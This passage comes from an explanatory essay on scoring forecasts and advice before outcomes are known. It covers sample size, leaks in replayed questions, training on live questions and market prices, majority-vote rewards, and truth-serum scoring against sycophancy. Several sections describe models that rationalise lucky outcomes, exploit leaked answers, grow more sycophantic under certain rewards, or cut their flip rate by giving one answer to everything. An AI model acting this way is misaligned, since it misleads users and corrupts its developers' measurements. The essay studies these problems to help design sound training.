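At 50 dissents a year, it takes about 15 years to tell the better analyst from a typical dissenter. Few analysts dissent that often, and at ten dissents a year it would take 77 years. In a single year with 50 dissents, the better analyst would score at or below the typical dissenter's average nearly a quarter of the time.

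The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. A jump in steel prices can push many plants over budget in the same year, so an analyst who predicted overruns will be right about all of them at once. If each pair of results from the same year has a correlation of 0.05, the boss needs 3.45 times as many cases, which would take 53 years at 50 cases a year.

Exceptional skill takes fewer cases to detect, only about 80 against the same benchmark for an adviser who is right 70% of the time. Probabilities also help, because they show how far the adviser disagreed with the consensus. If the consensus is always 80% and the adviser correctly says 60%, it takes about 190 questions to show that the adviser's consensus-relative score is really above zero.

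A developer can collect results much faster. *FutureWorld* produces about 320 resolved questions a day, so it passes 770 in less than three days. That record is good evidence about next-day questions, although results from the same few days may depend on shared causes. For rare events, the developer is no better off than the boss. Lee and colleagues give the example of American presidential elections, which happen only once every four years, each time in a different context.

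When many questions depend on one event, a reckless forecaster has a good chance of ending up with the best record. Paleka and colleagues describe someone in 2023 who has to forecast American politics in 2025 and sees the presidential election in between as an even bet. He could pick a winner and make all his other forecasts as if he were sure of it. Suppose that each of 100 questions has a 90% chance of going one way if his candidate wins and a 90% chance of going the other way if his candidate loses. An honest forecaster says 50% to all of them and gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. The gambler says 90% or 10% and can expect 0.09 if his candidate wins and 0.73 if not. His average of 0.41 is much worse, but half the time he beats every honest forecaster, so a boss who promotes whoever has the best record will often promote a gambler.

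Luck can also affect how a model reasons. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise that outcome. If a plant goes over budget, training favours an answer that explained why an overrun was bound to happen over one that weighed the evidence available at the time and gave a 70% chance of one.

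Luck cancels out over many similar questions, so the danger is greatest when such questions are rare or the model sees the same event repeatedly. The survey describes the mechanism as possible but not established, and relies mainly on a 2026 preprint by Singh, Reddy and Chopra. They propose scoring a forecast against how often the event happened in similar situations. If 14 of 20 similar plants went over budget, the target would be 70% instead of 0 or 100%. But a rate based on 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and somebody has to decide which plants count as similar.

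### Advice whose outcome nobody sees

A boss who follows advice learns how a plant turns out only if the advice favoured building it. Suppose she cancels a plant if the analyst puts the chance of an overrun above 50%. If she builds it, she later fines him in proportion to his Brier score. He believes the chance is 40%. If he says so, she builds, and his expected Brier score is 0.24, so he can expect a fine. If he says 60%, she cancels and he pays nothing. The scoring rule no longer rewards honesty, because his report decides whether she can apply it. The expert in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model had a similar reason to recommend the safe option.

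The boss can remove this incentive by giving the analyst a penalty of 0.25 for every cancelled plant, the same penalty he would get for a forecast of 50% whatever the outcome. An analyst who believes 40% then prefers that she build, because his expected penalty is 0.24 instead of a certain 0.25. One who believes 60% can't gain by persuading her to build, because any forecast of 50% or less has an expected penalty of at least 0.25. But he gets the same penalty for saying 60% as for saying 90%, so he has no reason to work out which is right. The boss also has to keep to the threshold she announced.

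To score the warnings themselves, she would have to ignore some of them at random. If she builds 5% of the plants he warns against and multiplies his penalty on those by 20, his expected penalty is the same as if she built every plant. This could make sense for small loans or online advertisements, but few bosses would risk building a bad factory to test an analyst.

Good advice can also look wrong because it changed what happened. Say a plant has a 70% chance of going over budget, the analyst says so, and the managers respond by watching costs, which lowers the chance to 40%. His expected Brier score is then 0.33, worse than the 0.21 he could have expected if nobody had listened. In their survey, Xu and colleagues raise the same problem for markets, where published forecasts can influence the events they predict, and note that existing tests of forecasting models don't yet show how large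 this effect is.

Training on past events avoids the problem of forecasts changing outcomes, because nobody acted on the model's forecasts at the time. But the historical record still doesn't show what would have happened if people had chosen differently. A developer who collects data on finished plants sees only those that a boss approved, probably because they looked affordable. A model trained on that data could underestimate the cost of the kind of plant that bosses usually turn down.

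### Replaying old questions

The forecasting studies described earlier mostly avoided the wait by replaying past events with later information hidden. But this doesn't remove the bias towards quick questions. If a model's training data end in January 2026, they may already include reports on the progress of a plant begun in 2023, and hiding later articles can't remove what the model learned from them. The longest question without this problem therefore covers about the time since the training data ended. Lee and colleagues note that an older model allows longer questions but is weaker and has less information about recent trends. They suggest also using past events that models recall poorly.

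The answer to a replayed question can leak in several ways. One is through the date of the result. For example, a question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100 could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no", since she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers this way.

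Leaks of this size matter. A model that knows nothing about the future gets a Brier score of 0.25 if it assigns a 50% probability to every question. If it can work out the answers to 10% of the questions, its score falls to 0.225. This 10% improvement is close to the 12% reported in the first forecasting study described earlier, although its researchers took precautions against this particular leak.

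Another weakness of questions written afterwards from news reports is that they can hint at their answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that dataset were too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers answered over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly.

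Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic. Each page may have been genuinely old, but the search engine's ranking seems to have reflected later events. Removing pages that contain later information wouldn't prevent this. It can also make a model look too good, because the original version of a removed page might have misled the model.

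A model may even have information about events after its developer's stated cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November visit.

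A leaked outcome inflates a model's test score. In training, it also rewards the model for spotting clues that a live question won't contain. Ye and colleagues prove that their reward favours honest forecasts, but the proof assumes that no outcomes leak. They limited the model's searches to a dated archive and used only events that took place after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised the results. Xu and colleagues regard dated archives as a useful control, but say that nobody yet knows how well scores on replayed questions agree with scores on live ones.

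### Scoring several forecasts of one event

Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 training events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking for forecasts on several dates. They score each forecast separately with a proper scoring rule, so the model scores best on average by reporting its actual estimate on each date.

The same method could help a dissenter who sees a problem early. Suppose an analyst correctly puts the chance of success at 60% on four dates, while the consensus falls from 80% to 70%, 65% and finally 60%. If the boss scores only the last date, the analyst's expected consensus-relative score is zero. If she scores all four, his expected total is 0.0525, and more than three quarters of it comes from the first date. The boss would still need to make sure that the analyst's own arguments hadn't caused the consensus to fall.

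Asking on several dates doesn't make the result arrive sooner, so the model still learns nothing until the event resolves. Asking repeatedly also does little to reduce the effect of luck, because the 3,965 tasks have at most 1,028 independent results, and a single surprise can make all the forecasts of one event look bad. Ye and colleagues allowed for this in their confidence intervals for Forecast-Dojo by treating all the forecasts of an event as one group.

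### Training on live questions

The surest protection against leaks is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. Each evening at 20:00, *FutureWorld* gives a model 500 questions drawn from 72 websites. The model has to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the system saves four attempts at each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the results, scores the saved attempts with the negative Brier score and updates the model.

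Han and colleagues trained three small open models, with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days. They tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved as training went on. On a separate daily test over five days, all three trained models beat their untrained versions, and on certain days some also beat GPT-5.4 with web search.

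This shows that a model can learn from results that arrive after it has answered, at least when the delay is one day. Han and colleagues didn't compare live questions with replayed ones, so the result doesn't show that live questions train a model better. They also list as an open question how much of the improvement came from better use of prediction markets.

Even with a one-day delay, an average of 35.65% of questions over five days had no available answer at the scheduled time, because a website was slow to publish or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The system discarded these questions. Delayed projects are often troubled, so discarding late answers could make a model too optimistic about whether things will go to plan. Han and colleagues waited an extra day in their daily test to recover more answers, but they say longer delays remain an unsolved problem for training.

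A developer could save a model's answers about new plants and score them three years later. By then, the developer would have changed the model a great deal or replaced it. GRPO trains a model by making its own recent answers more or less likely, so three-year-old answers from a different model would be a poor guide to how the new one should change. The developer could ask the new model the old questions instead, but its training data might already contain the results.

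## Scoring answers before the truth is known

When the true answer will come too late or not at all, a boss or developer can score advice against a substitute she already has, such as a market price, a majority vote, the advisers' predictions about one another, the ratings of people who have passed some checks, or a simulated outcome. Any of these can reduce the influence of her own opinion, but the adviser may then conform to the substitute.

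### Market prices

Suppose traders can bet on whether the plant will go over budget, and their price implies a 70% chance. The boss could pay the analyst straight away, based on the squared gap between the analyst's probability and the price. If the true chance is 60%, the squared gap between the price and the true chance is only 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24 for a single result, which is either 1 or 0.

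Averaging over many plants reduces the noise in their results, but it doesn't remove an error shared by all their prices. If market prices are always 10 points too high for plants of this kind, the average result of more than 24 independent plants is a better guide than the price. The survey by Xu and colleagues describes using prices in place of results as trading variance for bias, and attributes the bias to limited liquidity, herding and traders' mistakes.

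An analyst scored against the market price does best to repeat that price if he can see it and to guess it if he can't. This is Prendergast's problem with the traders in place of the boss. The analyst no longer gains by agreeing with the boss, but he also gains nothing by being right when the traders are wrong.

Levy trained small Qwen models, in three sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on the prices of the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The reward was the logarithmic score a forecast would earn on average if the price were the true probability. Before training, the models averaged between −1.66 and −0.98, depending on size. Afterwards they averaged between −0.42 and −0.31, better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's −0.62.

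These scores measure agreement with the market, not accuracy. Unlike Sonnet, the trained models had practised matching market prices, so the result doesn't show that they forecast events better. Levy suggests that models of all sizes levelled off at about the same score because they were given the same short news summaries. The scoring method may also be part of the reason, since even a forecast that exactly matches a 70% price scores −0.61.

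Levy also trained models on actual results, and they ended up answering 50% to every question. They can't be compared fairly with the other models, because they had different questions and searched Wikipedia instead of reading summaries. In a note added in October 2026, Levy says that the outcome-based results are weakened by dividing by the standard deviation, the flaw in standard GRPO described earlier.

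The coin-toss experiment with school maths is cleaner but has the same flaw. Over repeated runs, models trained on coin tosses gave the right number about 65% of the time, while one trained on the exact probabilities did so 75% of the time and one rewarded only for formatting about 67.5%. But the exact probabilities correspond to a market whose prices are always right, so the result shows the most that training on prices could help.

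Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained only on prices will find it hard to beat the market, and they recommend using outcomes as well. Suppose the developer scores an adviser's forecast with a logarithmic rule, once against the result and once against the price, and weights the two scores equally. An adviser who believes the probability is 60% and sees a price of 80% maximises his expected score by saying 70%. His answer still leans towards the crowd's, but a boss who knows the weights and the price can work out what he believes.

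Another combination they describe counts a forecast as correct if it is within 15 points of the price in the direction of the actual outcome. With a price of 60%, the correct range is 60–75% if the event happens and 45–60% if it doesn't. If the endpoints are included, an adviser that always repeats the price is always scored as correct, so this rule gives it no reason to dissent.

### Training a model on its own majority vote

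Most questions have no market, but a developer can always ask a model the same question many times. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which treats the model's most common answer as correct. In their experiments, the model usually wrote 64 answers to a question. Each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. The researchers then trained the model on 32 of the answers using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

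Rewarding answers that match the majority vote is the reverse of a minority reward. In the earlier example of one right answer among 32 attempts, checking against the truth gave the right answer an advantage of about 5.6. If the 31 wrong attempts all agree, a majority vote instead gives the right answer about −5.6 and each wrong one about 0.2.

Even so, the method raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME maths contest problems it trained on, without showing it any correct answers. Trained models also beat the majority vote of their original versions, and training on one test improved scores on others. Zuo and colleagues explain that as training goes on, better answers produce better votes, which in turn improve the answers.

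They also found that the rewards were right far more often than the votes. Early in training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched those that the true answers would have given. Wrong answers were widely scattered, so even when the most common answer was wrong, most other wrong answers didn't match it and correctly received no reward.

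That 92% is less reassuring than it sounds, because whenever the most common answer is wrong, only wrong attempts earn a reward. Wrong answers also scatter only when many answers are possible. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so when the majority is wrong, every attempt is scored wrongly. The results on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, fit this account. Six models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +4.9 points on GPQA, while the same models gained 5.4 to 27.3 points on AIME. But the science questions may simply have been too hard for the models. Zuo and colleagues found that the method helped less where a model knew less, with one model gaining 45 points on the easiest fifth of a maths test's difficulty scale and 17 on the hardest.

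Taking more votes doesn't correct a mistaken majority. If each answer to a yes-or-no question has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three answers is right 35% of the time, the majority of 31 about 13% and the majority of 101 about 2%. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this error from the luck of which answers the model samples. More samples remove the luck but not the mistaken majority, which a developer generally can't detect without outside information because a confident wrong majority looks just like a confident right one.

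Training then makes the mistake more common. Under the idealised training formula given earlier, with *β* = 1, a wrong answer that starts with 60% of the votes has 80% after one round and 92% after two. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and uses an outside tool to check the vote. Other remedies use only the model's own answers. Wang and colleagues' method updates the model more cautiously when the vote is close, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only if it meets strict criteria. Neither would catch an error that nearly every sample shares. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the majority may reflect a systematic error and that voting discards the minority answers, which may include the correct one.

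A majority reward would reinforce whatever the model already tends to do. If a user's false claim sways most of the samples, the reward would train the model to give in every time, whereas it would make the model firmer if most samples resist.

### Paying for answers that are surprisingly common

Dražen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, also scores people against one another. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted, so being in the majority isn't enough to earn a high score.

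Write *x*ₖ for the share of respondents who give answer *k*, and *y*ₖ for the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (an average taken on logarithms). A respondent who gives answer *a* and predicts a share of *p*ₖ for each answer earns:

score = ln(*x*ₐ / *y*ₐ) + sum of *x*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *x*ₖ) over all answers *k*

The first term is the *information score*, which rewards a surprisingly common answer. The rest is the *prediction score*, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

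Suppose 100 analysts say whether the plant will go over budget. Thirty say it will, although everyone predicted that only 15% would.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget | 30% | 15% | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| Within budget | 70% | 85% | ln(0.70 / 0.85) = −0.19 |

Everyone's prediction score is −0.07, so each dissenter earns 0.62 and each member of the majority loses 0.27. The boss can pay these amounts the same day, without waiting for the plant.

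Prelec's rule rewards a minority view when it is more common than people predicted, but it can heavily penalize a lone dissenter. If only one analyst in 100 gives a warning and everyone predicted that 5% would, her information score is ln(0.01 / 0.05), or −1.61, even if she is right.

The scoring rewards honesty because people's own evidence affects what they expect others to have found. Suppose the analysts think it equally likely that 40% or 10% of them will find signs of an overrun. An analyst who finds such signs thinks the 40% figure is 80% likely to be right, and expects 34% of his colleagues to have found them too. An analyst who finds none expects 22% of his colleagues to have found signs. The group's average prediction lies between these figures, so each analyst expects his own finding to be more common than the group predicts.

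If the group is large and everyone else is honest, an analyst who found signs of an overrun can expect an information score of 0.17 for reporting them and −0.12 for hiding them. An analyst who found none can expect 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for inventing a warning. Under a majority reward, all the analysts would say "within budget", because those who found signs of an overrun are a minority whether or not there will be one.

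The scheme therefore encourages honest dissent, but the formula doesn't take into account whether people are right. If the analysts have all read the same misleading report on ground conditions, they earn the most by honestly stating what it led them to believe.

### When the respondents are copies of one model

Prelec's argument needs many respondents who start from the same prior. Their private signals must be independent given the true share of each signal, and respondents with different signals must have different expectations about the others' signals. Copies of one model easily share a prior, and their answers are independent in the narrow sense that each copy samples its words at random.

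But the copies share the same training, so if surprisingly many samples predict an overrun, the developer learns that the model gives that answer more often than it predicted it would, not that several advisers found separate evidence. If the model could predict its own answers perfectly, no answer would be surprising and every information score would be zero.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used Prelec's score to train models against sycophancy. The researchers put a user's opinion before a true-or-false question and sampled 64 responses. Each response gave an answer and predicted the percentage of people who would answer "true". This stood in for predicting the percentage of the 64 samples that answered "true". GRPO then trained the models with the scores as rewards, without using correct answers.

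A response that repeats the user's view provably has a lower expected reward than an honest one in the limit of a very large group, whether the other responses are all honest or some are sycophantic. The proof assumes that each response either reports its private signal or repeats the user's view, that sycophantic responses occur independently at a fixed rate, and that the model's predictions account for that sycophancy.

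That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose 70% of the samples repeat a user's false claim.

| Predicted share repeating the claim | Information score for repeating it | Information score for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.34 | −0.51 |
| 75% | −0.07 | 0.18 |

The reward favours sycophancy as long as the model underestimates how common it is, so Mytsyk and colleagues expected sycophancy to rise at first, until the predictions improved. It did in four of the five runs that used some version of the score, but with one run per version, this could be chance.

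Their proofs also leave two gaps. If every response repeats the user's view and predicts that all the others will too, every score is zero and training can't correct the problem. If every response reverses the honest answer, the group earns the same information scores as an honest one. The first gap is more worrying because an ordinary chatbot starts out closer to honesty than to systematic lying. Mytsyk and colleagues also acknowledge that training may not produce honesty even when honesty has a higher expected reward.

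The main tests of the method used SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, with 800 questions for training and 100 for testing. With an ordinary prompt, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy when the opinion was included rose from 80% to 93%. The table compares these results with those from other rewards on the same model.

| Reward | Change in share of answers that flip | Change in accuracy under pressure |
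|---|---|---|
| Full truth-serum score | −19 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | +24 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −14 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18 points | +17 points |
| Peer Truth Serum | −15 points | +14 points |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 points | −13 points |

The full score did about as well as training on correct answers, even though it used none. The information score failed when used alone, as the theory predicts, because nothing kept the predictions accurate. With the prompt used in training, the flip rate of the model trained this way fell by 24 points, but only because the model had begun giving the same answer to everything. A developer who measured only flips would have thought the training had worked, but accuracy under pressure fell by 25 points.

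The theory doesn't explain why the prediction score worked almost as well alone, since that score doesn't depend on which answer the model gives. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt, which mentions a reward for surprisingly common answers, may itself have discouraged agreement. Peer Truth Serum rewards a response for matching another one, and rewards it more when the shared answer has been rare. In theory, the robust version rewards honesty even in small groups, but it gives no extra reward for rare answers, and it made sycophancy worse. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the extra reward for rarity matters most. The robust version's scores are also much noisier, which could explain its failure equally well.

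The benefit didn't extend reliably to other models. With the ordinary prompt, Phi-3's flip rate fell by 9 points, but the researchers had used correct answers to choose which saved version to test. The rates for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 rose by 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. Qwen3's flip rate started at only 10%, so it had less room to improve. In longer conversations, all five models held their positions for more turns on average, and the increase was statistically significant for three of them. But in two of the three kinds of conversation, a model could do well just by never changing its answer.

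A developer who has correct answers should probably train on them. Fine-tuning on examples where the user's opinion was unrelated to the right answer reduced SmolLM3's flips to 1%, with about one eightieth of the computation. The case for a truth serum is strongest on questions without known answers, but the main test used facts that someone could look up. Mytsyk and colleagues also accept that their reward would preserve a model's mistaken beliefs.

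### Giving more weight to reliable judges

The boss may instead have several people rate each piece of advice. If most of them reward flattery, averaging their ratings gives her a more precise measure of flattery. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner can get steadily better at earning such ratings and still fall short of the best available action by the same amount every time. They add that common methods for finding reliable raters also fail, because these methods judge each rater partly by agreement with the others.

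They propose checking the raters against a few facts or safety rules that the system can verify for itself. Every rater starts with the same weight. On a random sample of occasions, the system compares each rating *y* with a verified value *z* and updates the rater's weight:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−*η* × |*y* − *z*|)

Here *η* sets how quickly trust changes. The reward for the advice is the weighted average of all the ratings.

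Suppose four of five raters are sycophantic. On each check, the honest rater is off by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.9. With *η* = 1, the sycophants' combined weight falls from 80% to 45% after two checks and 7% after five. By then the honest rater largely determines the reward, so an adviser can gain by telling the truth even though most of his raters prefer flattery. Ghasemi and Crowley report that their method finds the best policy even when 80% of the evaluators are adversarial.

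Their proof assumes that honest raters are, on average, closer to the verified values than biased raters by a definite margin. They also consider raters who adapt to the checks. If the verified values are correct on average, with noise of size *σ*, a rater whose bias exceeds 2*σ* will lose influence. A strategic rater therefore has to keep the bias below 2*σ*, which leaves more room for flattery when the checks are noisier.

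The assumption could easily fail on the advice that matters most. A rater may be honest about arithmetic and building regulations, where she expects to be checked, but still reward analysts who endorse the boss's favourite plant. If all five raters do equally well on the checks, the four flatterers keep 80% of the weight. The boss would need checks that resemble the question she cares about, such as the costs of similar finished plants.

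### Judging advice by a simulated consequence

Another approach, a 2025 method called *RLHS*, has raters judge advice after seeing a simulation of what might happen if someone followed it. A rater who reads only the analyst's report may prefer a reassuring cost estimate of $4 million to a worrying one of $10 million. If she first sees a simulated project run out of money halfway through, she has a reason to prefer the higher estimate.

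A simulation can also score forecasts about a plant that the boss decides not to build, which will never have a real outcome. But it scores them against the simulator's assumptions instead of the truth. Suppose the real chance of an overrun is 70%, but the simulator produces one in only 40% of its runs. If a developer scores forecasts against those runs, an adviser who says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.33 and one who says 40% has 0.24, where lower is better. Against real plants, the accurate 70% forecast would have an expected score of 0.21 and the 40% forecast 0.30. Running more simulations makes the average score more precise, but the wrong forecast still scores better.

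As with the language models that check outcomes, a simulator's errors mostly add noise unless the adviser can predict them. If the simulator is another copy of the adviser's model, both may underestimate costs for the same reason, and the simulated plant will seem to confirm the advice. Scoring the adviser this way would reward it for reporting its model's actual predictions, even when a user disagrees, but training would not correct the model's mistakes.

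Even that benefit could disappear if the simulator reads the conversation. A sycophantic model that reads that the boss hopes for a $4 million plant may simulate one that costs $4 million, and the rater will reward the analyst for agreeing with the boss. The developer can reduce this risk by hiding the user's opinion and the adviser's reasoning from the simulator, and by using a model with different training. The developer can also test the simulator on plants whose costs are already known, but a simulator that does well on those may still be wrong about a kind of plant that nobody has built.
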